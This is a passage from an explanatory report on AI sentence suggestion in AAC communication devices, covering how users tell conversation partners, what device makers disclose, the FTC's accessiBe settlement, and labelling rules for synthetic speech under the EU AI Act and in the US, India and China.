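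The objection succeeds against any rule that asks more of Ruth than of a colleague who answers emails with smart replies, but it is less convincing as a reason to tell partners nothing. Pease and Griffiths observe that conversation depends on a shared understanding that people author their own contributions. Partners of AAC users have had particular reason to rely on this because conventional devices, as Beneteau (2026) describes them, speak the user's exact words. If a device starts to draft replies from overheard speech, Dan will be wrong to assume this and will not be able to tell by listening.

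Dan has a reason beyond curiosity to know where Ruth's sentence came from, because he can then check it with her. A colleague who sends a poor smart reply can correct it in seconds, but Ruth may be too tired to. Moulam worries that predicted responses will put more vulnerable AAC users at risk by giving them answers they wouldn't have chosen. For them, a partner who knows how the device works is a safeguard.

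### Ways of telling people without a permanent label

Ruth could disclose on request by storing two phrases, "I typed that myself" and "My device suggested that, and I agree with it", and playing whichever is true. This takes one selection and lets her decide whether to disclose. But people have to know that her device suggests words before they can ask, and an AAC user who meets many strangers could get very tired of the question. A user who can't read the suggestions can't answer the question, so whoever set up the device should explain to the people around them how it works.

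One general notice, like the explanation Weinberg could give his friends, would fill the first of these gaps: "My device suggests sentences. I choose what it says." Ruth could play it once to each new acquaintance. It is short, which the news study suggests is wise, and it tells people that she has a part in every message. People might still trust her less, because softer wording didn't prevent a loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments and because the notice creates the mixed setting in which the Replicant Effect appears. With friends, the notice is probably worth that risk, because they will see the suggestions sooner or later and it is better that they hear about them from her.

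Ruth could also reserve detailed disclosure for messages whose exact wording matters a lot, such as a medical decision or a witness statement. The same standard should apply to a speaking patient who submits a statement written with ChatGPT.

Who composed a message can matter as well as its exact wording. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research finding that people who use AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close ones. If Dan's mother dies, no decision depends on how Ruth phrases her condolences, but he may care a great deal whether they came from her. She could pick a graceful paragraph that the model wrote and tell him that it says what she feels. Or she could type "Sorry about your mum", which Dan knows would take her nearly half a minute.

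## What makers of communication devices tell users and buyers

Ruth can only tell Dan where a sentence came from if she knows herself, and that depends partly on her device. Its maker decides whether the screen distinguishes typed words from suggested ones, whether the AI is on by default, and where her words are sent. Smartbox, PRC-Saltillo, Tobii Dynavox and AssistiveWare, four established makers of communication software or devices, have all published something about AI. Only Smartbox describes a sentence-writing feature in enough detail for a buyer to check much of it.

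### Principles, and features a buyer can check

PRC-Saltillo's *AI Position Statement* is a few short paragraphs long. In it, the company promises to preserve "authenticity, privacy, and user control" but names no product or setting, so buyers cannot learn from it whether a PRC-Saltillo device writes sentences.

Tobii Dynavox's *Our approach to responsible AI* (2026) contains one firm commitment, never to use customer data to train AI models shared between customers. If the company keeps that promise, Ruth's private messages shouldn't turn up in a stranger's suggestions. But the promise doesn't cover where the company processes her data or how long it stores the data, and a buyer would need an audit to check that the promise is kept. Tobii Dynavox adds that AI has interpreted eye movements and predicted words in its products for years. Ruth couldn't type without that kind of AI, so nobody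 would want it switched off by default, and a buyer needs to ask specifically about AI that writes.

The AssistiveWare handout, by research lead Alyssa Hillary Zisk and chief executive David Niemeijer, analyses the field but describes none of the company's own features. Zisk and Niemeijer think the people most likely to benefit are fully literate and find checking a sentence easier than typing one, which describes Ruth well. They also complain that technology companies have added AI features without telling users clearly or letting them opt out.

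In the table, "not described" means the company's published AI statement or handout doesn't cover the point. The company's products may still have the feature.

| | Smartbox (Smart Prompt) | PRC-Saltillo | Tobii Dynavox | AssistiveWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | "AI should support communication, never control it" | AI should "empower — not replace" users' voices | AI should be "practical, trustworthy" | Consider each use of AI on its own merits |
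| Feature: writing AI off by default | Yes | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Feature: generated text marked on screen | In separate cells, if the page has them; no mark described after that | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Feature: user must approve | Normally, by selecting "Speak"; depends on the setup | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Feature: partners told | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
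| Feature: what is logged | AI tool keeps no earlier answers; Text Talker has a chat history | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Feature: where data goes | Prompt and message go to OpenAI | Not described | Not described, apart from the training promise | Not described for its products |
| "Voice" in its publicity | "protecting independence, voice, and identity" | "the voices of AAC users" | Word not used | Used for synthetic voices |

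### What Smart Prompt does with a message

Smartbox makes Grid, software in which users or their helpers build pages of buttons called cells. Smart Prompt adds AI to those cells. Zyteq, an Australian distributor, reproduces Smartbox's description in *Create AI-powered tools with Smart Prompt*. Someone first writes a prompt, such as "Turn these key words into a sentence", and attaches it to a cell. When the user selects that cell, Grid sends OpenAI the prompt and everything in the writing area, where the user composes messages. The answer appears in separate response cells or in the writing area.

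Smartbox's ready-made page *Text Talker AI beta* has five AI tools: Expand, Adjust, Translate, Similar Words and My Prompts. They work only after someone switches on online AI tools in the settings. According to *Smart Prompt*, from the Canadian distributor Bridges Canada, the user can also undo a change and restore the original text. These are good protections, and a buyer can test them in a demonstration.

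The privacy promise is less clear. Under the heading "Your data stays yours", Smartbox says it shares no identifying information unless the user includes it in the prompt or the writing area. But the tool works by sending the text in the writing area, and people's messages often include names and private matters. A later answer in the same material mentions only the prompt as an exception, so a buyer who read just that answer would underestimate what leaves the device. Smartbox does say that nobody will use the data to train future models.

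*Using the Expand tool with Trinity Joy* gives an example of what people type. Brenda Del Monte, a speech-language pathologist, had added the AI tools to the device of Trinity Joy, a woman she had known for years. When Del Monte came back, Trinity Joy told her, "IV Surgery Don't Want," then repeated "IV" four times. If Trinity Joy selected Expand on that message, OpenAI would receive medical information. The tool would also have to interpret the message as either refusing the operation or dreading the needle. Del Monte responded by guessing aloud, which gave Trinity Joy a chance to correct her.

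In a testimonial on Zyteq's site, Del Monte calls Smart Prompt "where real authorship begins", although Trinity Joy was already the author of "IV Surgery Don't Want".

### Whether the AI ever "speaks for you"

Smartbox promises, and Zyteq repeats, that "AI never acts on its own or speaks for you." Whether this is true depends on how someone has set up the page.

The promise holds if the answers appear in response cells. Suppose Ruth types "yes leave 9" and selects Expand. She might see "Yes, I'm leaving at nine" next to "Yes, but I have to leave at nine". She picks the second, which moves it to the writing area, where she can still edit it. Dan hears nothing until she selects Speak, which is a separate cell in Smartbox's *Chat and writing cells*.

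However, Smartbox's *How do I add a command to a cell in Grid 3?* explains that one cell can hold several commands. To save Ruth effort, a helper could send the answer straight to the writing area and add Speak to the same cell. If Grid waits for OpenAI's reply before running the second command, Dan will hear "Yes, I'm leaving at nine" before Ruth can read it. If Grid doesn't wait, he will hear "yes leave 9". A tester could find out which in a few minutes. Smartbox's training card *Commands* adds that a helper can attach commands to a whole page, to run every time it opens. If Smart Prompt can be attached this way, it could start without Ruth choosing it.

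Some users might want the one-press version, particularly those who work a single switch and find every extra selection tiring. They would still start the message deliberately, but they couldn't check it before it was spoken, so their press wouldn't count as approval. Smartbox could make its promise true by having Grid refuse to speak new AI text until the user selects Speak separately. Or it could allow the one-press version, warn whoever sets it up, and drop the word "never".

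Even in the safer setup, a buyer such as an insurer could take the promise "never speaks for you" to mean that the user chooses all the words, but Expand is meant to supply words. "AI can write a sentence, and you decide whether to speak it" would be harder to misread.

Smartbox also says that the AI acts only in the way "you have instructed through your prompt". The user may not have written the prompt, since Smartbox also recommends the tool to therapists, teachers and families. If a carer's prompt ends with "keep it cheerful", the AI will make the user's complaints sound cheerful, and the user may never learn why. A device could show the user each prompt and who wrote it.

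Smartbox is more open about its filter, saying that Smart Prompt allows "almost anything" but won't display very offensive words. The filter could leave out the most important words when a user reports what an abusive carer said, though Smartbox points out that users can always keep their own wording.

### Gavin Clifton on timing

Gavin Clifton, the author who expects trouble when he tells people about his AI suggestions, uses Smart Prompt. In a 2026 article for Communication Matters, the UK's AAC charity, he writes that before he had it, the conversation had often moved on by the time he finished a sentence, so he deleted it or used a short or pre-saved version. He writes that for many people timing is the personality, and he thinks the man spelling out every letter while the banter moved on "wasn't the authentic me", although people worry that AI makes a disabled speaker less authentic.

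This is a good argument. By his account, without the generated sentence he would often have said nothing, or something out of date, so the sentence should be compared with that. Critics tend to imagine he would have said the same thing in his own words.

But timing doesn't determine who wrote the words. The tools Clifton likes best turn a few keywords into relaxed banter, so some of the relaxed tone comes from the model. He knows this and is well able to make that choice, but someone who can't judge the tone of a sentence might reply on time with words that don't fit their personality. Clifton says he is still in the early days with the tool, and he gives no count of how often he edits or rejects its suggestions.

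He also values being slow. He and the songwriter Clary Saddler lead a group of disabled and non-disabled musicians who write songs using eye gaze and switches, without AI composition, and "the song takes exactly as long as it takes". He wants to decide for himself which occasions need speed. A device can support that if users can easily switch its AI on and off during a conversation, without searching through a settings menu.

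Clifton has no cloned voice and doesn't mind the ready-made AI voice he uses, so his argument for Smart Prompt doesn't depend on sounding like himself. He asks people who debate AI in AAC to notice who is taking part, because those who decide have often never been left behind in an ordinary conversation.

### The search for a code of practice

*Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)* (Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller, 2024) reports on a workshop at a UK national conference, where members of the AAC community were asked about AI that writes new language and AI that speeds up typing. Participants saw many benefits, but raised the risk of bias in language models and the need to make sure that users had really authored the output. They broadly supported a code of practice but asked how it would be designed and what it should contain.

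People who choose a conference session about AI aren't a representative sample of AAC users, and it is easier to support a code before anyone has written one. Still, the workshop shows that some of the concern about authorship came from within the field.

The same three researchers were due to lead a workshop at a study day in Leeds in September 2025, according to Communication Matters' *AAC and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The University of Dundee lists an April 2026 talk called *Development of AI-AAC guidelines for design and practice* (2026), which suggests the guidelines were still being developed.

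Professional guidance came first, in May 2026, when the Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT), the UK professional body, published 12 principles for its members. RCSLT's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that AI inside communication aids may not be visible as AI but needs the same critical oversight as any other AI. Therapists must be clear about when and how they use AI if it affects someone's care or personal data, and should ask for consent if it directly influences assessment, decisions or therapy. AI-generated material that contributes meaningfully to a report should be identifiable as such.

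The confidentiality rule could affect how therapists set up Smart Prompt, because it prohibits them from entering names, case details or transcripts into an AI tool unless their organisation has approved it for secure clinical use. A therapist would need that approval before writing a prompt that begins "Trinity Joy has surgery next week". Trinity Joy is free to send the same fact to OpenAI herself, but she can only make a sensible decision if someone has explained where the information goes.

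RCSLT wrote these principles for therapists, so they don't require a maker to mark generated text or keep a log. They also don't cover what Dan should hear. A code for makers could start with the features in the table, because a tester can check most of them on a device.

### accessiBe and the cost of an unsupported claim

In the United States, a maker that exaggerates what its AI does also risks action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. In January 2025, the FTC announced a settlement with accessiBe, which sells a website plug-in called accessWidget. The plug-in is unrelated to AAC, but the company sold it with a sweeping claim about what AI could do for disabled people.

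According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe advertised that one line of code would make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard. It claimed that the plug-in would meet 30 per cent of the requirements at once, that its AI would handle the other 70 per cent within 48 hours, and that daily rescans would keep the site compliant. The standard plan cost $490 a year.

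Manual tests showed otherwise. On some sites, keyboard users got trapped in a form or search box. On one, a screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. Restaurant pictures of filet mignon and bison filets had descriptions such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". Elsewhere, an image had the description "img_4534 scaled", which is useless, but at least a blind customer can tell that something is wrong. Like Ruth's "Yes, I'm leaving at nine", the bread description is fluent, and the listener has no reason to doubt it.

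The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly every site they checked, and that the company buried the product's limits in its terms of service and other subpages. It alleged that the company paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including one that cost $1,900, and sometimes asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored".

Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations and had to pay $1 million. The company's home page had claimed 167,743 customers, so the payment was about $6 per customer if that number was right. The order's restrictions on what the company can claim are probably the greater burden. For 20 years, accessiBe may not claim that its product makes any website compliant, or make other claims about how well it works, without competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people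 must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The FTC approved the final order by a vote of 3 to 0 in April 2025, and each violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

accessiBe says in its defence that no customer has ever lost a court case because the plug-in failed to support accessibility. This may reassure a shop owner who fears being sued, but it isn't evidence that a blind customer can use the shop.

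### The evidence behind "your own voice"

The order binds only accessiBe, but Samuel Levine, then director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said more generally that "overstating a product's AI or other capabilities without adequate evidence is deceptive". A maker that advertises "your own voice" should therefore work out what buyers will take the phrase to mean and have evidence that the claim is true in that sense.

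A claim that a device speaks in the user's own voice is easy to support if it refers to recordings. The app listing for Smartbox's *Grid for iPad* invites people to use "recordings of your own voice" through message banking, which is literally true. If the claim refers to a clone, the maker needs evidence that the clone sounds like the user, perhaps from listeners who knew the user's natural voice. "A synthetic copy of your voice" would also be a more accurate description of a clone.

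Many buyers will think that "your own voice" also means the user's own words, especially if the device writes sentences. A listening test can't support that claim. The maker would need to show how much of the wording users supplied and whether they noticed when the AI changed their meaning, for example by putting a false note in the device's records, as in the boat and train test. Speed figures can't support the claim either. *Smartbox Grid*, a page by the distributor Numotion, introduces word prediction and a correction tool under the heading "Efficient and authentic conversation". A count of saved keystrokes could show that the conversation is efficient, but someone would have to ask users whether it is authentic.

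Under the accessiBe order, if an advertisement targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the company must also make its required disclosures easy for reasonable members of that group to notice and understand. Someone who has just learned that they have ALS may read "your own voice" as a promise that they will be able to talk as before. An explanation on another page or in the terms of service would come too late.

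### Wording for a product page, a consent screen and a partner

The wording on the right is proposed for an imaginary device that works like Smart Prompt in its safer setup and also has a voice clone. The misleading versions are invented too.

| Where it appears | Misleading | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | "Speak in your own voice again. Our AI knows what you want to say." | "This device can speak in a synthetic copy of your voice. You can type every word yourself or ask AI to suggest wording. AI can change your meaning, so check each suggestion before you speak." |
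| Consent screen | "Make conversation easier? Your data stays private." Buttons: "Yes" and "Later" | "Turn on AI suggestions? When you use them, we send the instruction and everything in your message box to [company], which keeps it for [time]. This can include names and health details. Suggestions can be wrong. You can still type without AI." Buttons: "Turn on" and "Keep off" |
| Notice to partners | "You are hearing Ruth's own words." | "My device sometimes suggests the words. I check them before it speaks. Please ask me if something sounds wrong." |

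The product page describes sound and wording separately because a buyer can have one without the other. If the maker adds a speed claim such as "twice as fast", it should state beside the claim how much of the text the AI wrote and whether AAC users took part in the test.

The person whose words the device will send needs to see the consent screen. Smartbox's pop-up about age limits appears when someone turns on the online AI tools, so a helper who sets up the device could be the only one to see it. Smartbox also supplies a version that users can operate themselves, and helpers can add it to other pages. For someone who reads symbols more easily than text, a demonstration would probably work better than a paragraph. For example, the device could turn "yes leave 9" into a wrong sentence and let the user practise rejecting it.

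The partner notice is true only if Ruth checks each suggestion. If a helper puts Expand and Speak on one cell, the notice's middle sentence becomes false, and the device should warn the helper. The maker could supply the notice as an editable stored phrase and let Ruth decide when to play it, unless the law requires more.

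## What labelling laws require of an assistive voice

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the maker of a device that answers Dan by itself to make sure he knows he is dealing with AI. If Ruth checks a suggested sentence and speaks it in a private conversation, nobody has to notify him, even if a model wrote every word. Parts of the article fit communication devices badly.

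### The duties and the dates

Three duties in Article 50 could affect a device like Ruth's:

- Under Article 50(1), a company that supplies an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they know they are interacting with AI.
- Under Article 50(2), a company that supplies a system generating audio, images, video or text must put a machine-readable mark on the output and give people a way to detect it.
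- Under Article 50(4), anyone who makes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) interpret these duties with many examples. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out technical measures that companies can adopt voluntarily. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the Commission. Those that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

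The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave makers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. That period is now over, and it never covered the duties to tell people that they are interacting with AI and to disclose deepfakes. Audio that a device generated before 2 August needs no mark, so Ruth can keep her older clips as they are.

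A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for a large company and the lower one for a small company. A small device maker with sales of €10 million would risk at most €300,000.

### Makers, professional users and people at home

In the Act, a company that sells an AI system under its own name is a "provider". A device maker that builds OpenAI's model into its product is the provider of that product. It can rely on marks that OpenAI adds, but it remains responsible if they are missing or inadequate. A maker based outside the EU has the same duties if it sells in the EU. Moulam, the British AAC user, expects the Act to affect AAC users worldwide, partly for this reason.

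A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, meaning it decides whether and how to use the system. But people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity have none of a deployer's duties, so Ruth can chat to Dan in her cloned voice without disclosing anything under the Act.

Under the European Commission's interpretation, a person who speaks through an assistive device loses the exclusion for personal use when she regularly earns money from an activity or acts in a job, trade or freelance role. Talking to her family is clearly personal and giving paid lectures professional. A volunteer who speaks for a charity every month is harder to classify, because the speeches are unpaid but not purely personal.

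The exclusion does not apply to the maker. In the Commission's example of a family's Christmas card containing a deepfake, the family needn't label the deepfake, but the company whose software made it must still mark it.

The Act might cover people who build their own devices, as Tobias Weinberg did. An organisation that develops a chatbot for its own use counts as a provider, and the Act's definition of a provider includes individuals. Read literally, the Act might require an AAC user in Europe who built a similar app to mark her own speech, unless an exception applied. The Act excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research, but that wouldn't help someone who, like Weinberg, also used the app as his main device. It is hard to believe anyone intended this, and no regulator is likely to pursue such a case, but the guidelines don't rule it out.

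### What "assistive" means in the marking rule

Article 50(2) requires no mark when AI performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or when it doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. "Assistive" here means helping someone edit, as a spellchecker does, so a communication device with a language model doesn't qualify just because a disabled person uses it. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new.

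The guidelines cover communication aids separately. Their examples of content that needs no mark include AI content that "only transforms authentic human input" through technology that lets disabled people communicate. The Commission names AAC and "customized neural voices", which presumably include voice clones, and explains that they don't alter the content's meaning.

A few lines later, though, the Commission lists "synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice", which is what a voice clone does, among the changes that do need a mark. The guidelines are consistent only if the AAC example is a special rule for disabled people and the speech-synthesis example covers everyone else. On that reading, Ruth's typed sentence "Yes, but I have to leave at nine" needs no mark when her clone speaks it, because the idea and the words are hers and the software adds only the sound.

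This works less well for a general cloning service such as ElevenLabs, which Jennifer Wexton, Jules Rodriguez and Bradford Smith's family all used. The service receives text and returns audio, so it can't easily tell whether the customer is disabled, or whether she typed the text with her eyes or a program wrote it. The Commission lets a system with several uses leave minor alterations unmarked, but a service that can't tell which alterations are minor will probably mark everything. Ruth's speech might then be marked if her clone came from a general service but not if it came from an AAC company, although Dan would hear the same thing.

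### Four uses of one device

| What Ruth's device does | Must the maker mark the output? | Must anyone tell the listener? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks her typed words in a clone at home | Probably not | No | Whether the AAC example covers general cloning services |
| Expands her keywords into a sentence, which she checks | Text: too short to mark. Audio: perhaps | No | How much AI may add before it alters her meaning |
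| Answers Dan automatically | Audio: yes | Yes, through a notice the maker builds in | What counts as proper review by Ruth |
| Delivers a speech in her clone as part of her job | Same as at home | Perhaps, if the speech is a deepfake | Whether it is one, and whether Ruth or her employer must disclose it |

Keyword expansion is a hard case because the AAC example covers only AI that does nothing more than transform the user's input. If Ruth enters "yes leave 9", the device arguably meets that condition by offering "Yes, but I have to leave at nine", but it changes her meaning if it offers "Yes, I'm leaving at nine". The maker has to decide whether to mark the output before knowing which sentence the device will produce.

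The European Commission considers whether a change affects the meaning, style or intent of the content. It is unclear how this test applies when a device expands three keywords into a sentence, because the keywords have almost no style to change. A cautious device maker would mark the audio of every expanded sentence and leave typed sentences unmarked.

Brain implants have the same problem. A decoder like Casey Harrell's turns attempted speech into sentences, so it fits the AAC example well. But if the language model turns Ruth's "bills" into "pills", it has altered her meaning. It would be odd to require the maker to mark only the model's mistakes, since the maker can't identify them.

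In practice, only the audio will have a mark. A text watermark is a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words, and software needs many words to recognise it. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt text shorter than 200 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model works with), which is roughly 150 English words. Weinberg's logged messages averaged 8.5 words, and Ruth would need about 15 minutes to type 150 with her eyes. Plain text also can't carry metadata, which is information stored with the content in a file.

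The maker may also have to tell Ruth that she is using AI. The European Commission counts using a chatbot as direct interaction with AI, but not using auto-completion, so Weinberg's grey endings would need no notice. A tool that rewrites a message on request falls between the two, and putting "AI" on its button would easily settle the matter. The Commission allows an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but not when the users include disabled people for whom it is less obvious, so the maker shouldn't assume that the exception applies.

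### When the device answers for her

Whether the maker must notify Dan depends largely on whether Ruth approves the words before the device speaks them. The European Commission doesn't consider a customer to be interacting directly with AI when customer service staff use it to help write their messages. It also requires no notice for AI replies that people have "properly reviewed and sent". Ruth is in a similar position when she reads a suggestion and selects Speak.

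Suppose instead that the device hears Dan ask about Friday and answers "Sounds exciting! What's the plan?" before Ruth can read the reply. Dan is now talking to the machine, so the maker must have built in a notice telling him so. The maker can't avoid this duty by arguing that Ruth could have stopped the reply, because the Commission warns against using the mere possibility of human review to get around it.

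The Commission suggests that a voice system start with a spoken statement, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant", and considers a tone alone insufficient. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone, must also disclose whom they are acting for. Ruth's device could say, "This is Ruth's AI answering. She hasn't checked this reply." One notice to each new listener is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as health advice. It also expects an honest answer whenever someone asks whether they are talking to AI.

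The guidelines don't explain what "properly reviewed" means in conversation. A user who presses a symbol without understanding the sentence has hardly reviewed it. It is also unclear whether the maker must stop a helper from putting Expand and Speak on one button. A regulator would do better to ask whether the device gives Ruth the time and the means to check a sentence than to make her prove how carefully she reads, which would be intolerable.

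### A speech at work

Suppose Ruth's employer asks her to present its annual results, and she types the speech and delivers it in her cloned voice. She is no longer acting privately, so the deepfake rule can apply. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an existing person, animal, object, place or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Text can't be a deepfake, as Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* points out, so this rule applies the same way whether Ruth or a model wrote the speech.

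The clone certainly resembles an existing person. Whether it falsely appears authentic depends on who is listening. Colleagues in the room can see Ruth's eye tracker and know that she isn't speaking with her mouth, but someone who hears a recording on the company's website might think she is. The European Commission wants deployers to consider the whole foreseeable audience, and misleading part of it may be enough to meet the test. The test doesn't require an intention to deceive, so Ruth's honest intentions make no difference.

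Her consent may not help either. One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results, presumably with the chief executive's approval. The AAC example supports the opposite conclusion, but the Commission gives it under the marking rule and doesn't repeat it for deepfakes.

It is also unclear who would have to disclose. Employees acting under their employer's instructions aren't separate deployers, so the duty would normally fall on the company. But Ruth chose the device and decides how to use it, which the Commission counts as authority over a system. An employer worried about a fine might ask her to use a stock voice at work. The Commission could prevent this by confirming that the AAC exception extends to deepfakes.

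Until then, one sentence at the start is the safe choice. For audio, Bontcheva and colleagues require a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning. Wexton's line in Congress came about 500 words in, which would be too late. For visible labels, the code calls for a design built around the letters "AI". On a screen behind Ruth, those letters could easily suggest that AI wrote her speech. The code encourages deployers to add what the AI has changed, and Ruth would be wise to do so: "I wrote this speech. You are hearing an AI copy of my old voice."

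The Act allows more freedom in how comedy is labelled. Rodriguez's stand-up would probably count as an evidently artistic work, so the disclosure could be made in a way that doesn't spoil the performance.

If a model drafted Ruth's speech and the company published the text online, the rule on matters of public interest might apply. But the rule exempts text that someone has properly reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. Smith's statement "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft" comes close to meeting those conditions, so even if the Act had applied to his posts on X, it might well not have required him to mention Grok. Article 50 also doesn't prohibit a false description such as "typing this straight from my brain".

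### What Article 50 leaves out

Moulam writes that the legislation appears to require makers to flag AI-generated content. The legislation does require this for some audio, but with a mark that only software can read, and the guidelines may exempt much of what AAC users say. Moulam also argues that a simple on/off button for AI isn't enough, because a user might press it by accident or misunderstand it. He calls for an audit trail when an algorithm changes a data set.

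Article 50 does not require a better switch or an audit trail. The code makes logging optional, limits it to the AI's output, and gives users control over what the company keeps. This protects Ruth's privacy, but a log of only the AI's output can't show which words she typed.

Consumer law gives buyers more help. The European Commission notes that EU law prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, and that a seller may have to disclose an AI function before the customer is bound by a contract. A maker that sold generated sentences as "your own words" could therefore face legal action for misleading buyers, as accessiBe did in the United States, even if the maker complied with Article 50.

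### Synthetic voices on American telephones

In the United States, Ruth's difficulty would be whether she may use a synthetic voice to phone someone at all. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", mainly to stop mass automated calling. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices, including clones, count as artificial. Callers who use one need prior consent from the person they call, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies.

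Read literally, this covers Ruth when she calls a mobile or home number. Her stock voice was arguably artificial under the 1991 wording too. Friends who gave her their numbers have probably consented, but a plumber whose mobile number she got from a neighbour may not have. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call. A lawsuit over one eye-typed call is very unlikely, but a cautious telephone company might block calls like hers.

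In August 2024, the FCC proposed an exemption for artificial-voice calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities who use technology, including AI, designed to help them communicate by telephone. The exemption would depend on the caller's disability and the purpose of the technology. It doesn't seem to distinguish a sentence that Ruth typed from one that a model wrote. Unless the FCC adopts the proposal as a final rule, Ruth would have to rely on consent.

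She might also win in court. The US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law, so a judge could decide that Congress never meant to restrict a live conversation through a speech synthesiser.

### Audible labels in India and China

India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it, and audio must start with an audible notice. The rules exclude software used solely to improve accessibility, as long as it doesn't generate or alter any material part of the underlying audio or video. This exclusion covers captions but doesn't clearly cover a voice clone, because Ruth starts with text and the software generates all the sound. Taken literally, the rules could require an online cloning service to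 put a notice before every sentence she speaks. A plainly robotic stock voice would probably need no notice, even if a model wrote the words.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require providers of synthetic speech either to add a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of the audio, or to show a prominent label in the app. The accompanying national standard bases the rhythm on the Morse code for "AI". Providers must also add a hidden label to each file's metadata.

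The Chinese measures have no special rule for communication aids. But a provider can supply content without the noticeable label to any user who asks, if it explains the user's own labelling duties and keeps a record for at least six months. Ruth could use this route without proving that she is disabled, but the provider would know that she had asked for unlabelled speech.

### Exempting AAC users or labelling everyone

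An audible label on every sentence would take up a lot of AAC users' time. Weinberg composed 6,564 messages in three months. Speaking them all with a two-second notice would have added more than three and a half hours, although he had accepted suggested words in only 153 of them. Dan would also stop noticing a warning that came before everything Ruth said. The European Commission raises the same concern about "banner blindness", where people learn to ignore a notice they see too often.

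An inaudible mark on every cloned voice, including those of AAC users, is easier to justify. It takes none of Ruth's time, and it could help her show that a recording she never made is synthetic. An exemption for AAC users would also help fraudsters, because an app that makes unmarked clones for Ruth could make them for anyone who claims to be disabled.

An automatic filter that rejects marked speech could hang up on every AAC user who calls, as Kadeem's bank hung up on him. Marking all cloned speech therefore seems reasonable only if banks and telephone companies give callers another way to show who they are and don't treat the mark as proof of fraud.

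### What a marked file cannot tell Dan

Suppose Ruth's device marks all its audio, and Dan wonders whether she wrote "Sure, I love our Fridays at the club". If the mark survives being played aloud and recorded again, as Bontcheva and colleagues want, he could record her on his phone. He would then have to find the right detection tool and submit the clip while Ruth waited for his answer. He might need to try several tools, since companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Few friends would go to this trouble, and Ruth might well resent it if one did.

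The European Commission doesn't expect the mark to inform people who aren't looking for it. The Act requires that people be informed at the latest on "first exposure", and for marks the Commission interprets this as the moment someone decides to check the content. For deepfakes, it doesn't accept a hidden mark in place of a label that people can see or hear.

The result wouldn't answer Dan's question anyway, since the mark concerns the sound and not the words. The code allows tools to report what proportion of the content AI generated, but all of the sound is synthetic even when Ruth has typed every word. The maker also couldn't add "Ruth typed this" to the mark, because the Commission says that marks should concern how the content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

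The guidelines let makers leave out the mark on real-time content that nobody records or passes on, if marking isn't technically feasible and the people exposed to the content know that it is AI-generated. The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality, but an unrecorded conversation through Ruth's device could qualify if marking live speech proved infeasible. The device's maker would then have to make sure Dan knew that the words were AI-generated, which would help him more than a mark he would never check.
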